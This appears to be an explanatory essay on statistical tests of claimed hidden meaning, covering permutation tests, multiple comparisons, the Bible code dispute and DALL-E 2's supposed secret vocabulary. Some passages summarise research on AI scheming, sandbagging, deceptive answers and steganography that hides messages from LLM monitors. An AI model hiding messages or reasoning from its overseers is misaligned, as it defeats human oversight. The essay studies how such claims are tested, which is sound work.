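# Testing claims of hidden meaning in AI outputs against chance

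## What chance can produce, and how to measure it

A claim of hidden meaning in AI outputs holds that a text, an image or the numerical activity inside a network carries a message or concept that ordinary reading does not reveal. People have reported secret vocabularies, messages hidden in innocent prose, reasoning in coded language, and single artificial neurons that stand for recognisable ideas. To test such a claim against chance, investigators work out what an observer would have seen if there were no hidden meaning, and compare that with what the observer actually saw. The arithmetic is old and mostly easy, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right comparison early enough.

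Suppose someone is reading answers from a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They notice that four sentences in a row begin with H, E, L and P, and they suspect a message.

### Four claims in one suspicion

The suspicion that an AI output has hidden meaning includes four claims: that a pattern exists, that it carries information, that the model uses the information, and that the model means to hide it. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as proof of another.

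Anyone can check that the letters are there. The claim worth testing is that words appear among the initials more often than they would in ordinary writing, and testing it requires calculating that ordinary rate.

A pattern carries information only if someone can learn about something else from it. For example, an acrostic might name the topic of the user's question. To show that it does, a reader would need a decoder, a rule that turns an output into the claimed message. The reader would have to fix that rule, apply it to texts that weren't used to devise it, and identify the topic more often than a guesser would.

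Whether the model uses the information is a causal question, so only an intervention can answer it. The reader could reword the four sentences to change their initials but not their meaning, give the text back to the model, and see whether the continuation changes. For comparison, the reader could reword the original sentences just as heavily while keeping their initials.

Psychologists met this confusion in the 1980s, when campaigners in North America warned of backward messages in rock records and treated the presence of the phrases as proof of harm. Vokey and Read, in *Subliminal Messages* (1985), called this mistake the fallacy that presence implies effectiveness. They made their own backward recordings, so that the messages were certain to exist, and tested whether the content affected listeners. Listeners could tell a man's voice from a woman's 98.9% of the time. When asked to sort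 the statements into five kinds, such as nursery rhymes and advertising, they got 19.4% right, where guessing gives 20%. The voice task was a positive control, a case with a known signal that shows a test can find one. Without it, a sceptic could have blamed the failure on bad recordings.

Researchers usually look for information inside a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe's success does not show that the model depends on what the probe reads. A model can also depend on information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both in an image network that counts squares and rectangles. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that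 represent the objects, but replacing that activity with activity from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same replacement changed the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer deceptively about whether statements were true. They split the model's activity into features and ranked these twice, by how strongly a truth probe weights each one and by how strongly the model's answer responds to it. Deleting features that ranked high both times flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The random deletions matter most here because they provide the baseline for judging whether 6%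 is a large effect.

Intent to hide is the hardest of the four to establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had estimated how often such an apt pair would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace documented and counted everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers had been cueing the signs without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, but they see the same gaps in some of the AI research. In one study, researchers counted unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, though an ordinary bad move would look the same. In another, researchers trained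 or instructed models to underperform, and the result is also consistent with models simply following instructions.

A four-letter acrostic is far from enough evidence of hidden meaning. The mundane explanations are that a user asked for it or that something in the prompt invited it. The reader would have to rule these out and then show, for instance, that acrostics appear when the model has something to conceal and stop when it can state the same thing openly.

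### Null models and permutation tests

It is best to test first whether the pattern exists. This requires a null model, which is a stated process that contains no hidden meaning and shows what an observer would see if the claim were false. It also requires a test statistic, a single number, defined in advance, that measures how strongly the data show the claimed pattern. Here it could be the number of places in a text where four successive initials spell a word from a list written beforehand. The p-value is then the probability, under the null model, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed.

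A permutation test builds the null model out of the data, by shuffling the labels or pairings that the claim links together. Suppose an answer has 60 sentences, and a listed word begins at six of the 57 possible starting places. The reader puts the sentences in random order, counts again, and does this 999 times. Every shuffled text has the same initials as the real one, so a mere abundance of handy letters cannot produce a difference. If 12 of the 999 shuffled texts contain six or more listed words, the p-value follows from a formula that *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) gives in its standard form:

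p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

B is the number of shuffles, so p is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

Both of the added ones count the real text. If the null model is true, the real order of the sentences is just one more random order, so there are B + 1 arrangements in total, and the denominator needs the extra one. The numerator needs it too, because the real text's result is at least as large as itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that including the unshuffled arrangement among the shuffled ones makes the formula a plain proportion. Under the null model, the real text is equally likely to land at any rank, so its chance of landing in the top 13 of 1,000 is 13 in 1,000.

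Leaving the ones out of the p-value formula allows a p-value of zero, which would mean that chance could never have produced the result. No finite number of shuffles can show that. The omission is nearly harmless with a single test, but it causes false positives when there are many. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of a geneticist who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 of them will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these will still be zero after any correction for the number of tests.

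The formula also limits what a test with few shuffles can show. With 19 shuffles, the lowest possible p is 1/20, which just meets the customary threshold of 0.05. Increasing the number to anything up to 38 makes the threshold harder to meet, because a single shuffled result as large as the real one is still enough to miss it, and each extra shuffle is another opportunity for that to happen. With 39 shuffles, one such result gives a p of 2/40, which still meets the threshold. With 999 shuffles or more, the effect is small.

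A shuffle test can detect only the structure that shuffling destroys. Shuffling sentences destroys their order, but the order of sentences in real prose is not random even when there is no code. If a model lists countries alphabetically, for example, their initials will be in order without any hidden message. A small p-value would then correctly indicate that the order isn't random, but it wouldn't be evidence of a code. A claim that an acrostic names the text's topic needs a different test, which keeps the texts intact and shuffles which topic goes with which text. Claims about a network's internals can be tested against other null models, including the same network with random weights, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends.

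Sometimes no good null model is available. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text or image so that nobody notices it. Anwar and Piskorz (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that the classical tests for it require a known distribution of message-free signals, which nobody can have for the reasoning a language model writes. They propose testing for the information a pattern carries, rather than for the pattern itself, by comparing how useful the text is to someone who can decode it and to someone who cannot.

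### The acrostic sum and the problem of many looks

You can calculate by hand the chance that the first letters of consecutive sentences spell a word as short as HELP. Suppose that each letter in the word has about a 5% chance of starting any given sentence, and that the sentences' first letters are independent. The chance that four particular sentences spell one particular word is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 160,000, but this doesn't account for the other sentences and words that could have produced a match.

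But the reader did not choose the word or the place beforehand. FREE or OBEY would have been just as striking, and so would HELP twenty sentences later. Suppose the reader would have accepted any of 5,000 four-letter words, starting at any of 1,000 places (20 in each of fifty 23-sentence answers). That gives five million possible hits, each with a 1 in 160,000 chance, so the expected number is about 31. Overlaps between neighbouring places do not change this figure, because expected counts add up even when places overlap.

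| What the reader fixed before looking | Ways to succeed | Expected hits by chance |
|---|---|---|
| HELP, at one named place | 1 | 0.000006 |
| HELP, at any of 1,000 places | 1,000 | 0.006 |
| Any of 50 alarming words, at any place | 50,000 | 0.3 |
| Any of 5,000 words, at any place | 5,000,000 | 31 |

The same four letters belong in every row of the table, and the rows differ in what the reader had committed to. This is the problem of many looks. It gets worse when the reader also makes choices after seeing the data, because then nobody can count the looks, and statistical corrections for many tests require that count. A reader who found nothing in the first letters might have tried the last letters, or every second sentence, or reading upwards, and would have reported whichever one worked.

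The 5% is a rough figure, and some initial letters are much more common than others. *POL 345*, a handout for a quantitative analysis course, gives 0.7% for words beginning with K and 6.3% for words beginning with O. An average of 4% would lower the expected hits to 13, and 6% would raise them to 65, so finding a hit would be weak evidence of a hidden message at either rate.

The handout's letters come from a real case, in which having many chances to find a pattern was a poor excuse for the one found. In 2009 Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, vetoed a bill with a letter in which seven consecutive lines began with the letters of a two-word obscenity. A spokesman called it a coincidence. Language Log's *The Gubernator's acrostic mischief* quotes him as saying, "When you do so many vetoes, something like this is bound to happen." The Independent reported that the spokesman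 also said "poet" and "soap" had appeared in the margins of other vetoes.

This reasoning is right. The blog post *What Arnold Schwarzenegger and the microwave background have in common* (2009) makes the same point with a lottery. Nobody is astonished that Mary Jones won, because somebody was likely to. The relevant probability is that of something like this happening, which is far larger than the probability of this exact event. The acrostic calculation also predicts words like "poet" and "soap". If each of 1,700 veto letters offered a single starting place, about fifty of them would contain some four-letter word.

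The numbers count against the spokesman's explanation. Multiplying the handout's frequencies for the seven letters gives about 1 in 485 billion, and the estimates Bialik collected from mathematicians and others in *Cracking the Code Math for a Veto Message* range from 1 in 180 billion to about 1 in a trillion. Even if we count one try for each of the roughly 1,700 bills Schwarzenegger had vetoed, and assume that a thousand other phrases would have caused the same fuss, the chance is still only about 1 in 285,000. One of Bialik's sources, the researcher David Graff, searched the governor's other letters, and "espy tit" was the edgiest phrase he found.

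Even here the probability depends on the null model. The statistician Philip Stark ran six calculations on the letter, discussed in *null and vetoed* (2009), and the results ranged from 1 in 2,520 to 1 in 487 billion. The first figure comes from taking the seven initials as given and only shuffling them, since seven letters with two alike can be arranged in 2,520 different orders. *null and vetoed* rightly doubts that this model makes much sense, because it ignores how surprising it is to have those letters at all. Stark suggested the better approach of drawing whole sentences at random from the governor's other vetoes, stringing them together, and seeing where the line breaks fall. For a language model, the equivalent is to draw sentences from its other answers.

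Even long words can turn up by chance if the search is free enough. The computer scientist Brendan McKay took a short email from Bialik and found "measures" by counting backwards four letters at a time and "events" by counting backwards five. He put the odds at one in a billion, even allowing for every starting point and every skip. But his program had searched for every word in a dictionary, and he had built a story around two of the many it found.

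### Seeing patterns in noise

McKay knew he was searching for patterns, but the reader who spots HELP has usually run the same search without noticing. People readily find patterns in noise, especially when they expect them. In *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, Müller and Hartmann (2023) showed 723 people grainy pictures, some of them pure noise, and asked half the participants whether each contained a face and the other half whether it contained a house. When a quarter of the pictures in a batch did contain a face or house, people reported seeing one in 15% of the pure noise pictures. The figure rose to 22% when half did, and to 26% when three quarters did. Believers in the paranormal made somewhat more of these mistakes, but the effect was small compared with that of the task itself, so the reader of the acrostic need not be especially credulous.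 So many people saw something in two of the noise pictures that Müller and Hartmann looked at them again, agreed that they seemed to contain facial features by chance, and dropped them.

A specific suggestion appears to influence what people hear more than a general expectation does. Vokey and Read picked out phrases that stretches of backward speech happened to resemble, such as "I saw Satan" in a reversed reading of *Jabberwocky*, and asked people to listen for them. When given one such phrase, 83.1% of listeners reported hearing it, and 81.5% of those said they were hearing it for the first time, though they had already listened to the passage repeatedly. The phrase also had to resemble the sounds in the recording, since listeners mostly did not hear phrases that fitted a different one.

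Giraldi, Frosolone and colleagues (2026), in *False but phonologically plausible linguistic priors induce cross-linguistic auditory illusions*, found much the same with 21 Italian speakers and English pop songs. Someone who has just read "le galline con le spine" (hens with spines) tends to hear it in "Like a wheel, gonna spin it". Participants were told to judge only how similar the sounds were, so their ratings are better evidence of a resemblance than of a full illusion. There is weaker evidence that vaguer hints have an effect. *Paranormal experiences, sensory-processing sensitivity, and the priming of pareidolia* reports a larger study that did not reproduce an earlier finding that people hear more voices in noise if the experimenter describes the recordings as paranormal.

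Everyone sees the acrostic once the reader has pointed it out, so their agreement is poor evidence of a hidden message. A better check is to mix the text with some shuffled texts, give them all to people who have not heard about HELP, and ask what they find.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose the reader now gives up on the single text and writes a program that scans model outputs and flags suspicious ones. Three numbers determine what a flag is worth. The base rate is how common real messages are among all the texts examined, before any test. The detection rate is the share of real messages that the program flags, which statisticians call its power. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags anyway. Bayes' rule combines them:

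P(message, given a flag) = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose 1 text in 10,000 carries a hidden message, and a program catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million texts, 100 carry a message, and the program flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean texts. Of the 10,098 flagged texts, 99 carry a message, or about 1 in 100.

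A flag from the program is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of a message from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The probability is still low because it started so low. For half the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, roughly the base rate of messages.

The same calculation shows why a p-value is not the probability that a claim is false. Someone who announces a hidden message whenever p is 0.01 or less has a false positive rate of 1%, but how often the announcements are right depends on how often there was a message to find. Nobody knows the base rate of secret acrostics in language model output, but few people would put it as high as 1 in 100 before looking. A second test of the same quality would raise the share of flags that are real to about half, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A second program would help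 much less if both programs wrongly flag poems in which a user had asked for an acrostic.

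## The Bible code: a permutation test undone by flexible choices

A permutation test can be calculated correctly and still give a misleading p-value if someone chose the data with the result in mind. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns the Hebrew text of Genesis. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) reported that evenly spaced letters in the text spell the names of famous rabbis, and that these names lie closer to the rabbis' dates of birth or death than expected by chance. The rabbis lived many centuries after Genesis was written, so a real effect would be something like a miracle. *Statistical Science* published the paper as a "challenging puzzle", and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999) later explained that the editors had not meant this as scientific approval.

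### Letters at equal distances

An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled by taking every nth letter of a text from some starting point, ignoring spaces. For example, "can a kite" contains "cat" with a skip of three. Skips can be any size and run backwards, so a long text contains an enormous number of these words. Witztum and colleagues accepted that a single striking find, such as "hammer" crossing "anvil", could be an accident. They asked whether related words lie unusually close together across a whole list of pairs.

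To define closeness, they imagined the text winding around a cylinder in rows of equal length. If the rows are 50 letters long, letters that are 50 places apart in the text sit directly above one another, and a word with a skip of 50 becomes a compact column. For a given row length, two words score 1/δ, where

δ = f² + g² + l²

Here f is the distance on the cylinder between neighbouring letters of the first word, g is the same distance for the second word, and l is the shortest distance from a letter of one word to a letter of the other. Two words therefore score well if each is compact and they lie close together. The program summed the scores over up to 20 row lengths and many occurrences of each word, giving more weight to an occurrence if no other occurrence of that word in a large stretch of text had a smaller skip.

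This total also depends on how long the words are and how common their letters are. To correct for that, Witztum and colleagues compared each pair with up to 124 distorted versions of itself, in which the last three gaps between letters were lengthened or shortened by up to two places. The final distance is the share of versions, including the original, that score at least as well as the original. It runs from 1/125 for a very close pair to 1 for a distant one. They summarised the distances by counting those of 0.2 or less and, separately, by multiplying them all together. They applied both methods to the full list of names and again to a list without names of the form "Rabbi Abraham", which gave four test statistics.

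### The rabbis and the shuffled dates

The first list held 34 rabbis, each with at least three columns in an encyclopedia of great Jewish figures. To avoid any appearance of fitting the test to the data, Witztum and colleagues then compiled a second list, of 32 rabbis with between one and a half and three columns, and ran the significance test only on that list. Each rabbi had several names, and the researchers credited the list of names to Shlomo Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University. They wrote the day and month of each date in three forms, roughly equivalent to "May 1st", "1st of May" and "on May 1st".

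The permutation test kept each rabbi's names together and shuffled which rabbi's dates went with them. Witztum and colleagues used 999,999 random shuffles plus the true pairing, for a million in all. On the best of the four statistics, only three shuffles beat the true pairing, so it ranked fourth and p was 0.000004. They multiplied this by four because they had tried four statistics, and got 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000. Their abstract rounds it to 0.00002. Six control texts, including part of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and several shuffled versions of Genesis, showed no effect, and the best rank among them was 211,777th.

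McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999), in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, repeated the test with 200 million shuffles and got an even smaller p-value. They also found a weakness in the test. Rabbis differ in how many names and dates they have, and the true pairing happens to produce more word pairs than about 98% of the shuffled ones, whatever the text. The statistician Persi Diaconis had proposed a version that first reduces each combination of a rabbi and a set of dates to a single distance, and this version gives results hundreds of times weaker. But the team could not show that the weakness explained the original result. They were willing to agree that something other than luck had produced it, and they looked for the cause in the list of names.

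### How much freedom the names left

Rabbinical literature refers to the same man by his given name, his surname, the title of his book or one of several acronyms, often with more than one spelling of each. McKay and colleagues found more than twice as many usable names as the list contained. The choices were also inconsistent. McKay points out in *Codes in War and Peace* that the list has three spellings of one rabbi's surname (Zacut, Zacuto and Zacuta) but leaves out common variants of others.

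A few such choices could change the result greatly, because multiplying the distances gives the smallest ones great influence. One of the 102 names improved the result tenfold by itself. Removing the five most influential names weakened the result by a factor of 860, and removing the four most influential rabbis changed it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

Bar-Natan and McKay (1997), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, set out to show that this freedom was enough to create the whole effect. They openly adjusted the list until it worked in a Genesis-length section from the opening of the Hebrew *War and Peace*. The version that McKay and colleagues describe keeps 83 names, deletes 20 and adds 29, often just exchanging one valid spelling for another. The same permutation test then gave a significance level of one in a million for *War and Peace* and nothing of interest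 for Genesis.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose there are 20 rabbis with one date each, and a name counts as a hit if its owner's date is among the 10 dates nearest to it in the text. In a text with no code, any spelling has a 50% chance of being a hit. Now suppose every name has four acceptable spellings, and the person compiling the list checks the text first and picks a spelling that hits wherever there is one. A name then misses only if all four spellings miss, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

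| Acceptable spellings per name | Expected hits out of 20 | p-value for that many hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 4 | About 19 | 0.00002 |

The p-values come from treating the 20 names as independent coin tosses, which is close to what happens when the test shuffles the dates. The shuffled pairings average 10 hits because nobody picked spellings to suit them, and only about 1 in 50,000 reaches 19. Someone who could choose among four genuine spellings of each name would get 19 or more hits about 64% of the time. Running more shuffles would only make the misleading p-value more precise. To correct for the choice, the compiler would have to choose the spellings again for every shuffled pairing. The shuffled pairings would then also average about 19 hits, and the true one would no longer stand out.

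### Signs that the list was tuned

The freedom to tune a list does not prove that anyone tuned it, so McKay and colleagues changed details of the experiment that should hardly affect the result if the code were real. They tried 67 other reasonable formulas for the distance δ, and none improved the permutation result for either list. Names chosen because they do well under one formula will tend to do worse under others, even if nobody ever tried the others. McKay and colleagues therefore did not accuse Witztum and colleagues of testing all these formulas, and they put no probability on the pattern. A result that was extreme by luck would also tend to weaken under small changes, so the pattern is better evidence against a real code than for tuning in particular.

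The dates show a similar pattern. Hebrew has at least eight regular ways of writing a day and month, which can be combined in 255 ways. Witztum and colleagues used a combination of three, and it gives the best permutation result of the 255 for the second list. They had already settled on these forms with the first list, so they could not have picked them to suit the second. But we would expect this result if someone had chosen the second list's names because they did well with those three forms.

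### Attempts to repeat the result

If the effect were real, names collected by someone with no knowledge of the results should show it too. McKay and colleagues asked Simcha Emanuel, a historian of the rabbis at Tel-Aviv University, to compile names without consulting the original list. The best of the four p-values was 0.233 for the 32 rabbis of the second list and 0.404 for 26 new rabbis. Emanuel then studied the first list and imitated its practices in a corrected version of the second, which gave 0.254. McKay and colleagues pointed out two remaining differences in style, and after Emanuel made some changes, the overall p-value was 0.066. This was the lowest from any of these attempts, but still about 4,000 times the original figure.

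A committee that included Rips and Bar-Natan examined a related claim by Harold Gans, who had used the rabbis' cities in place of their dates. It engaged outside experts who did not know how their data would be analysed. Bar-Natan (2002), in *Bible Codes*, gives the ranks from the committee's two experiments as 463,406 and 578,075 out of a million, both close to the middle. Aumann and Furstenberg (2004), in *Findings of the Committee to Investigate the Gans-Inbal Results*, concluded that neither test had confirmed the code. Another member, Isaak Lapides, rejected the report, and Cross-Currents' *Well, Not Quite Settled* quotes his complaint of "extreme carelessness" and dozens of errors. Aumann conceded that one expert had supplied some mistaken data. Such mistakes reduce a test's power, so the failures are weaker evidence against the code than they would have been with clean data. But the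 original lists also had mistakes, and McKay and colleagues counted at least seven in the choice of rabbis alone.

Changes to the text over time are a further difficulty, because inserting or deleting a single letter destroys every equidistant sequence that spans it. McKay and colleagues found that deleting 10 letters at random from Genesis weakens the result by an average factor of 4,000, and that deleting 50 eliminates it. The surviving fragments of Genesis among the Dead Sea Scrolls differ from the modern text at rates from 1 letter in 1,200 to 1 in 20, and even the lower rate comes to about 65 letters over the whole book. Some defenders reply that today's code is the remnant of a stronger one. But the damage should then have fallen mostly on sequences that span long stretches of text, and the first list's result disappears without those sequences.

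### Witztum's answer

Witztum (1998), in *A Refutation Refuted*, correctly replied that arbitrary rules for choosing names do no harm if the person choosing does not know which names will succeed. In the example above, someone who picked spellings without looking at the text would still expect only 10 hits. Witztum maintained that Havlin had worked this way, so the dispute is about whether Havlin did.

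The early records do not confirm Witztum's claim that the names were selected blind. McKay and colleagues found that in a lecture around 1985, Rips said "we" had taken every reasonable variant of a name and did not mention Havlin. Preprints from 1986 and 1987 thanked Havlin only for advice. The earliest statement McKay's group found that Havlin had prepared the names dates from about 1992, and Havlin did not write down the rules until 1996. None of this proves that anyone tuned the list, but the claim of blind selection depends on recollections from years later.

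Witztum's best evidence against tuning is a set of names that Havlin had left out by oversight or for forgotten reasons. Seven were usable, and Witztum found that adding them would have improved the permutation result to about 1 in 5.5 million. Someone seeking every possible advantage would presumably have included them. But tuning can work without being thorough, since five names were enough to change the result by a factor of 860.

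Witztum also objected that the *War and Peace* list broke Havlin's rules. In the second part of *A Refutation Refuted*, he called eight of its names fabrications. McKay and colleagues answered that the original list broke the same rules. They also revised their own list, which then performed better. Menachem Cohen, a Bible scholar at Havlin's university, saw "no essential difference" in quality between the original list and theirs. An outsider can hardly judge the individual spellings, so the failed replications matter more than this exchange.

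Witztum argued that Emanuel's list had fewer names and that these performed about as well as a random selection of the original ones. A shorter list does have less statistical power. McKay and Kalai replied in *Replication of the famous rabbis experiment* that an expert who lists fewer names will mostly keep the well-known ones, which ought to do best if the code is real. But Emanuel's names performed 250 times worse than a similar number of names that appeared only on the original list. McKay and Kalai also reported that Witztum had pressed Emanuel to change spellings and had used a different spelling of one name in the reanalysis. They suggested that similar exchanges with Havlin could have biased the original list without his knowledge, which is plausible but unproven.

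In *סיגנל של מערכת צפני ELS*, Witztum (2020) proposed a test that avoids arguments about spelling. If a list was tuned to one stretch of text, the effect should fade when the stretch is doubled, because the list wasn't tuned to the added half. This happened with the *War and Peace* list, where both statistics became at least 1,000 times weaker. When Witztum extended Genesis into the books that follow it, the count of close pairs gave a result about 2,300 times stronger. When the words in the added half were shuffled within verses, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the resulting texts showed as large a rise.

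The published 1994 result came from the other statistic, the product of the distances, which became about five times weaker. Witztum reported the larger of the two changes, but he did the same for the comparison texts, so the p-value accounts for that choice. He also argues that added noise should have caused a much steeper fall. But the test reuses the disputed names, and he devised it after decades of working with them, so it is a poor substitute for testing names that someone else has collected blind.

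## The "secret language" of the image generator DALL-E 2

The freedom to choose after seeing the results also shaped a well-known claim about an AI system. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, made pictures from written prompts. The text it drew on signs, in books and in subtitles was mostly gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that some of this gibberish worked as a prompt. For example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which they copied from a picture of two farmers, produced pictures of birds. They concluded that the drawn text was not random and that the model seemed to have developed a hidden vocabulary.

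That conclusion is much broader than the bird example supports. A nonsense string can consistently affect an image generator's output without having any special connection to the text that the generator draws, and a few such strings are not a language.

### From picture to prompt

Daras and Dimakis, of the University of Texas at Austin, could only send prompts to the model and look at the pictures. They asked for pictures likely to contain writing about a chosen subject, using prompts such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They transcribed the gibberish, used parts of it as new prompts, and checked whether the resulting pictures had a subject in common. "Vicootes" gave vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds. Repeating the farmers prompt gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which, when used as a prompt, produced bugs about half the time and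 mostly other animals otherwise.

They then joined the two phrases with the word "eating", and some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They took this as a sign that the phrases could combine as words do in ordinary language. But bugs are a likely food in a picture of a bird eating, whatever the last four words of the prompt are. The obvious control was to keep "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating" and change the gibberish after it, but the paper reports no such test.

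The paper also doesn't state how many strings Daras and Dimakis tried. In a passage on limitations in the version from June 1, 2022, after critics had responded on Twitter, they explain that they selected parts of the drawn text and tested them, and that finding reliable prompts "requires a lot of experimentation". Elsewhere they acknowledge that some strings gave random images. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a news item about the paper, notes that even the bird phrase's success rate came from "an unspecified number of attempts". Because trying more strings makes a chance success more likely, one success in five strings would be stronger evidence of hidden meaning than one in five hundred.

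Daras and Dimakis also had some freedom in how they transcribed the text in the images. A prompt about two whales discussing food produced subtitles that the paper gives as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", or "something close to that". Their project page gives "Wa ch zod rea". The string produced images of seafood, which they counted as a match for the whales' conversation. They also counted images of birds as a match for the farmers' conversation, since the farmers might have been discussing birds that were damaging their vegetables. A tractor or a rainstorm would have suited the farmers just as well, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a miss.

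### Hilton's checks

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the phrases and replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, Hilton got sea-related things when he added "3D render" to the bug phrase and pictures of grandmothers when he added "cartoons". An ordinary word like "beetle" should keep its meaning in both contexts.

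Hilton also repeated the whale prompt. IFLScience's *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* reports that the first few pictures had no legible text, so he kept going until one did. It contained "Evve waeles", which he judged to be either nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He was also selecting strings, but he stopped at the first one he could read rather than the first one that worked. That rule is fairer, though it added only one string to the evidence.

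However, Hilton conceded that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" on its own produced birds every time. Daras and Dimakis had found that it also produced birds fairly consistently in several artistic styles, though it sometimes produced flying insects.

Having many strings to choose from cannot explain this result. If 1 in 10 pictures made from random gibberish contained a bird, the chance of getting eight birds in a row from a phrase already chosen would be 1 in 100 million. The bird phrase kept producing birds in new pictures, whereas the rabbis' names lost their effect when other people collected new ones. Selection might explain why Daras and Dimakis found such a phrase, but only if phrases like it are reasonably common.

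### Why nonsense can produce birds

DALL-E 2 split prompts using byte pair encoding, which keeps common words intact and breaks rarer strings into fragments. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, turned these pieces into a list of numbers, and DALL-E 2 generated a picture to fit. The list works like a position on a map where similar subjects lie close together. Any string can be split this way, so every string has a position, which is the same each time.

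In a Twitter thread, the AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) argued that this explained the whole effect. In his view, random strings can point to consistent regions of the map, so their connection to the drawn text is spurious. Daras and Dimakis themselves made a similar conjecture, that CLIP put the bird phrase close to "bird".

In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) suggested why the phrase might produce birds. Apodidae and Ploceidae are the Latin names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers, and CLIP splits them into fragments that partly match those in "Apoploe". The phrase would then be something like an accidental misspelling of the two names. Millière called this a possible and perhaps partial explanation, and did not test it. If it is right, other nonsense beginning with the same fragments should also tend to produce birds, and replacing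 those fragments should weaken the effect.

The gibberish in the pictures also has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI's own paper on the model, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), suggests that CLIP's numbers may not record spelling precisely, and points out that splitting words into fragments hides their letters from the model. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified another cause in diffusion models such as DALL-E 2, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They trained one on images of 16 parentheses in which the left and right kinds each appeared an even number of times. It soon drew clear parentheses, but only half of its images followed the rule, the rate expected by chance. The model was drawing each symbol mostly independently of the others,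 which can produce real letters in meaningless combinations.

Bach noted that the drawn text somewhat resembled what the user had asked for, as "waeles" resembles "whales". "Vicootes" may therefore have produced images of vegetables simply because it was a garbled spelling of "vegetables".

A permutation test could have checked whether the text DALL-E 2 drew in its images carried information about their subjects. The investigators would take the first legible string from each of 50 prompts, give it to DALL-E 2 as a new prompt, and ask people who had not seen the original prompts to match the new pictures to the 50 subjects. They would then check whether the true pairing gave more matches than nearly all shuffled pairings. To show a hidden vocabulary, the strings would also have to produce more correct matches than ordinary misspellings equally far from the correct word.

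### Words made to order

Millière reversed the order of the experiment. He chose a subject and made up a nonsense word for it before looking at the pictures, so he could not choose the meaning to suit the result. His first method joined pieces of words from several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 generated pictures of birds. It generated bugs for "insekafetti" and rabbits for "coniglapkaninc". Millière showed samples for nine such words, without selecting the best pictures, and found them highly consistent.

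The second method relied only on a general resemblance. Invented species names in mock Latin produced living things, and "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village. When he added English fragments to the mock Latin, he got more specific results, such as cute mammals for "cutiosus adorablensis". The bug phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", also looks vaguely Latin, which may explain why it produced a mixture of bugs and other animals.

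Millière also tried his words on DALL-E mini, a model with different training data and a different way of splitting words. Many of his words worked on both models, but not all.

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterfly | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | birds | birds | houses |
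| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lizards | houses |

These failures make sense if the associations come from each model's own word fragments and training captions. Millière suggested that the houses could count as successes of the second method, because both the words and the architecture look French. This argument is weak because he made it after seeing the pictures, and because "eidelucertlagarzard" starts with pieces of German and Italian.

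The experiments show that someone who knows how these models split words can invent nonsense words that influence their output. Millière did not report how many invented words failed and did not compare them with random strings, so his results can't show how often nonsense produces consistent pictures by chance.

### The missing comparison

To find out how unusual the bird phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" was, testers would have needed to compare it with a few hundred random strings. Each string would have the same number of words and letters as the phrase, and would split into the same number of fragments, of about the same rarity. DALL-E 2 would draw 16 pictures from each string, and the testers would keep them all. People who had never heard of the claim would see all the pictures in random order and pick the main subject of each from a list written beforehand. Ordinary words such as "teapot"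 would serve as positive controls.

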